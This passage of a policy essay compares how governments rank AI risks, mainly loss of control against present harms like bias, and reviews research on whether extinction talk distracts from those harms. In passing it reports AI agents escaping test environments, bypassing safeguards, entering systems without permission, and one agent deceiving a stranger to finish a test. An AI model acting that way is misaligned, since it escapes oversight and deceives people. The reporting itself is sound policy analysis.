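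Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that ministers had explicitly excluded bias from the scope of the government's AI institute. He argued that the government had earlier promised to use that body to tackle a range of harms to people and society, and that it was unclear whether anyone else now had a plan to address them.

Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither man really addressed bias, which the government had named in November 2023 as one of the social harms the institute would explore. If the work was not changing, there was little need to announce that bias was outside its focus. The record supports Kyle better on other social harms, because the institute published its large studies of political persuasion and emotional reliance after the renaming.

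Ministers did not mention loss of control among the examples they used to explain the institute's new name, but the institute never stopped studying it. Two months after the name change, its researchers published their test of whether models can copy themselves. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

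### Burnham puts human control first

By October 2026 ministers had explicitly classed loss of control as a security issue. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) committed the government to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks. These risks included loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

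The bill sets tougher cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. These are mostly the organisations that an escaped AI system might attack or hide in. Requiring a hospital to defend itself helps against both human and AI intruders, but it does not make a developer's AI agent less likely to escape.

Officials were also looking at how to report near misses and how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though the law did not then require them to comply.

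On 30 November Andy Burnham went further. A day after the institute's directors had written to him about the risks, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and called this a core principle for all nations. His programme, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asks other countries to agree urgently on four "guardrails":

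1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

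The first guardrail is about loss of control. The second and third would help with almost any danger, including bias, if governments asked developers to report on it. Misuse appears only in the fourth, next to the benefits of AI, and the list does not mention discrimination or unhealthy reliance on chatbots. In 2023 Rishi Sunak mentioned loss of control last and called it most unlikely, so the order in which British prime ministers describe the risks has nearly reversed.

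Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". The UK institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, it is a better forum for this than a group of like-minded European states, but their membership also makes it harder to agree on anything demanding.

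At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. That sum pays for testing frontier AI, as well as for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown, so the share for work on loss of control is unknown.

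Most of the immediate domestic measures also concern cyberattacks. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, which would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill did not yet clearly cover government services like the one attacked, and ministers promised only to review whether it should. Burnham ranked human control first as a principle, but his firmest domestic commitments were against misuse.

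Britain has also not settled how much risk of losing control it would accept. Twelve days before Burnham's speech, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps. An aviation regulator can set a maximum failure rate for an engine part and reject a part that exceeds it. A principle that humans must *always* keep control implies an acceptable failure rate of zero, and no tester could show that a model had met it. The committee also gave digital rights a separate chapter, so its view of the problem was broader than the four guardrails.

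### The United States renames its institute twice

The first American mandate came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered civil rights, consumers and workers as well as dangerous models. It defined the most worrying class of model by three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Loss of control was listed last, but it was in the legal definition from the beginning, when British ministers were still calling it hypothetical.

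President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners new instructions that left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

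Lutnick told the US centre to develop voluntary standards with industry and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and to resist what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. His examples did not include loss of control. It could reasonably have been left out as not yet demonstrable in June 2025, when most of the evidence came from artificial scenarios. Since agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, at least control incidents would meet that standard.

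The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended investing in research on how to understand and control AI systems. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks.

Both governments therefore turned away from bias in 2025, but British ministers put the whole subject outside their institute's focus, while American officials dropped fairness between groups and kept political slant, especially foreign slant. When the US centre examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Political slant is also a social harm, but it stayed in the American mandate because officials could present it as a matter of national security.

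According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Federal departments were to use "superintelligence" instead, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump gave his reason on 4 December: "It's not artificial, it's super". The US centre was therefore renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

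This renaming seems not to have changed how the centre ranks the risks. NIST, its parent agency, updated its general AI page the next day under the title *Super intelligence*. The page describes research, testing, standards and best practice, none of which depends on whether the systems are superintelligent.

The new word, "superintelligence", could still cause trouble. It usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and for decades people have worried most about losing control of a system like that. Giella notes that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to it. He plainly did not mean existing software, such as the programs that answer questions at a tax office. Some agencies still write "AI", but if American officials use "superintelligence"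 for both kinds of system, a law or treaty on superintelligence will have to define it carefully.

The administration's testing priorities are harder to establish than its terminology. Trump's June 2026 order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), led to the unpublished framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As far as outsiders can tell, the scheme ranks cyberattacks first.

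### Congress and the hazard scale

Members of Congress have also ranked the risks, and loss of control has risen in their rankings. In 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models to reduce extreme risks from "biological, chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. These are all ways for people to attack other people.

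The bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covered a broader range of risks and defined loss of control very loosely. FedScoop reported that it would have the Department of Energy test AI for risks to national security, civil liberties and workers, and contrasted it with Trump's move away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. Senator Maria Cantwell also did not choose between kinds of risk. In October 2026 she outlined six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*.

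In November, Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act to add recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The same week, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. Both proposals address how fast AI improves as well as the risk that it escapes human control.

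By early December there were three serious bills in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where the US centre already sits, and provide for tests of advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before any release. None of the three is law. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although the administration removed "safety" from the name of its testing body in 2025.

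*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal and not adopted policy, would make loss of control a formal category. Its central idea is a common scale of hazard levels with required safeguards at each level, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Under the biosafety levels, a laboratory that handles a harmless bacterium needs little more than clean benches and handwashing, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed suits and its own air supply.

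The proposed scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together, check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies with full access to models and facilities. They would deal only with national security and have no role in content moderation, so they could do little about social harms.

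The unsigned text does not define the levels, and loss of control would be the hardest of the three risks to assign a level. Biosafety levels work because scientists know fairly well how a given microbe spreads and kills. A model's hazard level for loss of control would depend partly on the access its operators give it. The same model might belong at a low level in a customer service chatbot and at a high one when it runs a company's AI research, so the agencies would have to grade uses as well as models.

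### Where other governments put loss of control

The European Union comes closest to addressing every kind of risk in law. Its AI Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and most of the Act concerns uses such as hiring, policing and welfare, where discrimination is a central worry. The EU's AI Office, set up by the European Commission in 2024, oversees general-purpose models. The code of practice for those models requires signatories to examine four specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The first three would fit in an American security framework. The fourth covers some of the persuasion research that other governments treat as a social question.

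When South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, at a state research centre for electronics, the founders gave it three groups of risk to handle: the technical limitations of AI, human misuse, and potential loss of control. They also stressed that the institute would not regulate and would help Korean companies compete abroad.

India has a similar list of risks. In January 2025, ministers announced an AI Safety Institute organized as a network of universities and other partners. Its first projects included work on bias, deepfakes and auditing algorithms. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 then named loss of control as one of six kinds of risk, along with others such as malicious use and discrimination. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", so the listing of a risk does not mean that officials intend to slow AI development because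 of it.

China's stated position looks similar. In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body under the country's internet regulator, calls promoting innovation the first task of AI governance and makes preventing loss of control part of one of its five principles. The committee divides the risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise when people apply it, and wider secondary effects. It also added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

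The preface to the Chinese framework is more direct than many Western texts. It says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should pay attention and be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. It also predicts that AI will transform cyberattacks and carry online dangers into the physical world. The framework is guidance, not law, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what they enforce.

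Japan, Singapore and Canada started with testing methods and research. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, published a guide that September with ten things to consider when evaluating an AI system. The first three are toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, and fairness. Security comes later in the list, and loss of control has no heading of its own. These priorities are natural in a guide for ordinary businesses, because a company installing a chatbot is much more likely to have a problem with rude or false answers than with an AI escaping human control.

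Singapore turned a university centre for digital trust into its institute in 2024 and gave it four areas of work: testing, safe design, content assurance and governance. Content assurance means finding ways to tell real material from AI-generated material, so the institute's work covered at least one social harm from the start. Canada put C$50 million over five years into an institute that divides its work between independent researchers and projects chosen by the government, such as cyber security. The independent side has funded teams studying fake AI evidence in courts and models' bias against dialects. The institute also supports Britain's Alignment Project. Canada has therefore spread its money across work on both social harms and loss of control without announcing a ranking.

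| Body | Stated first priority | Place of loss of control | Place of social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Serious risks with security implications | Not among the 2025 examples; first of Burnham's guardrails in 2026 | Bias outside its focus; fraud and child abuse included as crimes |
| US centre | Standards, innovation and national security | Not among the "demonstrable risks" of 2025 | Fairness dropped; foreign political influence kept |
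| EU AI Office | Carrying out the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | One of four specific risks in the code of practice | Manipulation in the code; discrimination elsewhere in the Act |
| Canada's institute | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Supports alignment research | Funds work on fake evidence and dialect bias |
| Japan's institute | Methods and guidance for evaluation | No heading of its own | First three of ten points in its guide |
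| Singapore's institute | Testing and safe design | Not one of its four areas | Content assurance is one of the four |
| South Korea's institute | Handling AI risks while supporting Korean companies | One of three named groups of risk | Partly under technical limitations |
| India's institute | Home-grown tools for safe and trusted AI | One of six risks in the government's guidelines | Bias and deepfakes among its first projects |
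| China's framework | Promoting innovation | Part of one of five principles | Under application risks and secondary effects |

The texts in the table are not directly comparable, because some founded an institute and others guide a whole government or its companies. The order in which a text lists risks is also weak evidence of their priority. But the countries that name loss of control share no obvious approach to regulation, since they include the strictest regulator on the list and two governments that explicitly put innovation first. A government can evidently take the danger seriously in its official texts without accepting any particular view of how much to restrict AI.

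### What governments have signed together

Unlike national texts, joint texts show how much governments can agree on. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, published a short appeal, titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. Its signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, had 21 countries, and the text remains open to more.

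The risks in the leaders' statement are almost all about control. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not mention terrorists, criminals or biological weapons, and the only social harm they raised was that poorer countries could fall further behind in access to AI's benefits. Three years earlier, at Bletchley, governments had listed misuse and control together, along with fairness, privacy and bias.

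The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It is slightly odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, since only a government can force an unwilling company to test. The signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

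The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their absence matters because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Some of the six may still have agreed with the diagnosis. Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and a country planning its own agreement may not want to join another country's.

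France hosted the next attempt on 9 November, when six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a declaration in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had already signed the September call. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and the American, Chinese and British governments did not sign, though this declaration is also open to further signatures.

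In Paris, the signatories ranked misuse alongside loss of control. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus particularly on dangerous misuse in cyberspace and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Bias and emotional reliance on chatbots are not among its priorities. Half the signatories sell AI, which may explain why they wrote much more than the September group about the benefits of wide adoption.

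Their practical promises are more specific than those made in September. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public collection that could include testing tools and results. If they do, outsiders could compare a Canadian test of a model with a French one, which is very difficult now. They also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This promise means more in the EU, where the Commission can already fine developers, than in countries whose authorities have not yet set standards.

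The Paris signatories assigned part of this work to the network of national testing bodies. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China or India. Its first joint funding, of more than $11 million, went to research on the risks of AI-generated content, which are more a social harm than a threat to human control.

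In December 2025, members renamed the international network of AI safety institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, neither the British nor the American body was still called a "safety institute". The new name omits both "safety" and "security" and does not indicate which risks come first, which probably made it easier for ten governments to accept. Of the ten founding members, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore appeared on the Finnish list of leaders calling for control of frontier AI.

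## Does attention to extreme risk crowd out present harms?

An institute has limited staff and a minister has limited time, so attention to one danger can leave less for another. Many critics of the Bletchley summit thought talk of extinction was distracting governments from people AI was already harming. This objection, known as the distraction argument, is slightly older than the institutes.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models two years earlier, replied to the pause letter on 31 March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power among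 a few people. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it hides the responsibility of the people who build the systems.

In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its argument that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

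On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter. The TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers, organised it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, Privacy International and the main American trade union federation among the signatories. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. As examples of present harms, they cited workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. In the full letter, on the TUC's website, they add that dealing with these would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

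Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) at the US embassy in London on the day the summit opened. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. Then she described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

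Harris and the signatories of the open letter asked for a wider agenda, which an institute could adopt without giving up its work on loss of control. But Gebru and colleagues thought the extreme risks were imaginary, so they considered any money spent on those risks wasted.

The argument contains four separate claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- *Public concern.* People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
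- *Money and staff.* Work on extreme risks uses resources that would otherwise go to present harms.
- *Legislation.* Lawmakers busy with future catastrophes neglect harms that are happening now.
- *The word "safety".* "AI safety" comes to mean preventing extinction, so other kinds of safety work lose standing.

### Public concern

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich directly tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

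In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

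| Effect of the existential headlines on | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, uncertain | No clear effect |
| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | No clear effect |

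Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of that many tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard. The only result that looks like distraction, the fall of 0.42 points, narrowly missed that standard and did not recur in the larger experiment three weeks later. The existential headlines made participants more worried about existential harm, but participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

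These results are good evidence that worry about extinction does not simply replace worry about bias or lost jobs. However, participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments do not show what years of alarming coverage would do. Rating scales also let participants report more worry about every risk without trading one off against another. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room for a story about welfare claims, and an experiment in which researchers supply the headlines cannot measure that effect.

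The experiments are even less informative about ministers, who have to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats their bearing on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

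### Money and staff

The best test would be to compare how much each institute spent on each risk before and after ministers became interested in extinction risk. The UK institute does not appear to have published its spending or staff numbers by risk area, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

The AI Security Institute's published list of the risks it works on includes three kinds of misuse (cyberattacks, dangerous science and ordinary crime), autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight, and two social subjects, societal resilience and AI's influence on people. The list shows that the institute works on social harms, but it doesn't give the number of researchers on each subject.

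The institute's fund for alignment research is about £15 million, while its grants to 20 projects on wider risks to society total at most £4 million. This is the best financial evidence for the critics, but the comparison is rough. It leaves out the institute's own research, including its large persuasion experiments, and not all of the £15 million is solely for extreme risks, since alignment research can also reduce everyday misbehaviour in chatbots.

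Loss of control has not been the AI Security Institute's top priority either. In a job advertisement in early 2026, the institute described risk models for loss of control as "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It was only then building a new team to close the gap.

Larger sums have gone to security. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would give the institute an extra £120 million and spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, four security programmes received £415 million, about two thirds of the £621 million that the government itemised for AI. Some of that money is for extreme risks, since an engineered disease could kill millions of people. But cyberattacks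 on hospitals and ministries are a present harm too, so the spending can't be cleanly separated into present harms and future risks. The figures suggest that research on discrimination competes for money mainly with cyber security and biosecurity. Ministers also gave security and economic growth as their reasons for removing bias from the institute's focus in 2025.

The argument about money also holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The £100 million that became the institute's first budget was originally meant for building British AI and encouraging businesses to use it. Without the warnings about extinction in 2023, ministers might well have spent it that way.

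Attention to AI can also bring in new money. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropic foundations had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. That was more than the British government had given its Taskforce. The summit evidently did not stop the foundations from giving, though they might have given the money without it.

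The pattern may be different inside companies. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. A company that moved salary money from trust and safety to AI safety would be crowding out work on present harms. But technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs at the time, and the fact that both changes happened in the same year does not show that the cuts funded AI safety work.

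### Legislation and official time

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turned companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check most of the evidence themselves.

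California is their main example. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If lawmakers had been too preoccupied with catastrophe to deal with present harms, the results should have been the opposite. Laws elsewhere do not fit the crowding-out claim well either.

| Place | Laws on present harms | Laws on extreme risks |
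|---|---|---|
| California | Deepfakes (2024); companion chatbots (2025) | Bill vetoed (2024); SB 53 (2025) |
| US Congress | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes (2025) | Three serious bills, none passed by early December 2026 |
| Britain | Making sexual deepfakes of adults without consent (2025) | None specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | AI Act rules on uses such as hiring and policing (2024) | AI Act rules on the most capable models (2024), enforceable since August 2026 |

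The table includes only some of the relevant laws, and counting them gives a narrow rule on deepfakes the same weight as a large part of the AI Act. It also cannot show laws that were never drafted for lack of time. But governments that talked a great deal about catastrophic risks still legislated on present harms, often before they legislated on those risks.

Rules against AI discrimination have fared worse than rules against deepfakes. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, then postponed it the following year, before it took effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring, by up to 16 months. Concern about extinction had little to do with either decision. In both places the main complaints were that the rules burdened companies and that preparations for them were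 unfinished.

The critics have a stronger case about the summit itself. It lasted two days, and the British government restricted its agenda to misuse and loss of control, so sessions on the risks of frontier models took time that ministers could have spent on automated firing. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* records a related complaint from several research and campaign groups, that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts would further concentrate power in it.

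Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. This is a fair defence of one summit's agenda, provided that other meetings cover the other problems. It is a weaker defence of the guest list, because a union representing people managed by software could have contributed to a discussion of how humans lose control over decisions.

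The editorial's prediction that fear of AI would weaken the case for regulation has not come true. By December 2026 the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models, and members of Congress who feared catastrophe wanted a regulator with the power to block a release. Companies may still try to shape those rules in their favor, which is a separate problem from having no rules.

### What "safety" means

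In 2023 politicians used "safety" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that President Biden's executive order used the word broadly. Harris also defined it broadly in the speech announcing the US AI Safety Institute. The organisers of the Bletchley summit used the term much more narrowly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what researchers mean by AI safety. They searched two large academic databases, followed citations from 11 influential works, and screened nearly 2,800 papers, keeping 383. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails because its input is messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as a system changing its own code or resisting correction, and this group includes the few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh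 (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

The review refutes the idea that AI safety research is mostly about extinction, at least in academic journals and conferences. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in engineering, so the search found many papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. A paper on why a model misreads a blurred photograph, for example, is about neither extinction nor the harms in the open letter. The search did not include "fair" or "bias", so the review provides little evidence of how much research there is on discrimination.

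Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their review left out online forums and most papers not yet peer reviewed, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review cannot show whether the summit changed anything. Its findings are therefore compatible with the critics' complaint, which was about politicians and newspapers. They share that complaint, and worry that people who doubt the predictions of extinction will come to resist safety measures in general, including those for systems already in use.

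### The claim in reverse

Attention to present harms could also delay action on extreme ones. Deepfakes already have victims who can speak to journalists and write to their representatives, while a catastrophe that has not happened has none. Hoes and Gilardi found that participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so a politician who wants votes has good reason to start with the immediate harms. If new immediate harms keep appearing, politicians may never address the extreme risks.

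The California veto offers some support for this. Newsom worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, but he also objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. That objection is close to the critics' argument, and it helped to stop a law on catastrophic risk, although he signed another, SB 53, a year later.

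The broad meaning of "safety" may also have weakened political support for work on loss of control. In 2025 American officials removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same instructions to researchers. Testing for loss of control might have survived the change of president more easily if its supporters had kept it separate from disputes about race and sex. But the new administration also disliked AI regulation for economic reasons, so a narrower word might not have helped.

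Some evidence suggests that messages about present harms make the public more receptive to concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They say concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. A government with worried voters may find it easier to pay for an institute. Yet someone who fears losing a job to AI may want retraining or a ban on layoffs, neither of which would help testers find out whether a model can copy itself.

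Hoes and Gilardi's article does not report whether headlines about immediate harms made people less worried about extinction. They have published their data, so another researcher could check.

There is therefore little evidence that attention to extreme risk crowds out attention to present harms, or the reverse. In several of these cases, the wish not to slow AI down hindered efforts to address one or the other. It contributed to the veto of California's catastrophic-risk bill and the postponement of Colorado's discrimination law, and British ministers cited economic growth when they narrowed their institute's remit.

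### Work that serves both

Several researchers think people focused on present harms and people focused on extreme risks should cooperate because the same weaknesses cause both kinds of harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made this case in 2019. Price agrees and quotes their point that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now limit later choices. For example, if ministries get used to buying software that no outsider may inspect, they will probably buy much more powerful systems on the same terms. Price thinks that ignoring either kind of risk would needlessly limit what people can do about both.

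Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone who studies how today's chatbots will affect democracy over 50 years fits neither camp. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps make what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A trade unionist worried about unfair dismissals and an alignment researcher worried about deceptive models might both campaign for a law requiring independent AI audits, without agreeing on which danger is worse.

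*ARCHES* observed in 2020 that most technical research relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan thought that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, much as Kasirzadeh does in her accumulative hypothesis.

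Present harms and extreme risks can share a cause, because AI systems pursue whatever their training or instructions reward, even at the expense of what people want. A newer version of one chatbot was more persuasive than its predecessor but less accurate. The agent in the British incident of July 2026 deceived a stranger to finish a test. The harms were very different, but nobody had asked for either. The same fix may not work for both kinds of system, since one that works on a chatbot may fail on a system that can recognise when people are testing it.

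Incident reporting could help address both extreme risks and present harms. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, with common categories for their causes. A developer would report an agent that got out of a test, and a ministry would report a program that wrongly flagged disabled claimants. Investigators might find the same fault behind both, such as a lack of monitoring.

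The benefit depends on who must report and what counts as an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report, but they would rarely learn that a ministry's decisions were unfair, and most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. A register built on those rules would contain almost nothing about discrimination. To cover present harms as well as extreme risks, it would also need reports from the organisations that use AI and a much lower threshold for harm.

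Swoboda and colleagues cite cleaning training data of bias and abuse as a measure that helps with present harms but may do nothing about existential ones. Developers can remove text that links certain names with crime or low-paid work, and the resulting model may treat job applicants more fairly. But if instrumental convergence is right, a model with no prejudice would have just as much reason to resist being switched off. Tests of whether a model can rent computers and install a copy of itself address loss of control but do nothing for the job applicant. An institute that can afford only one of these measures has to decide which matters more.

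## Which risks should come first

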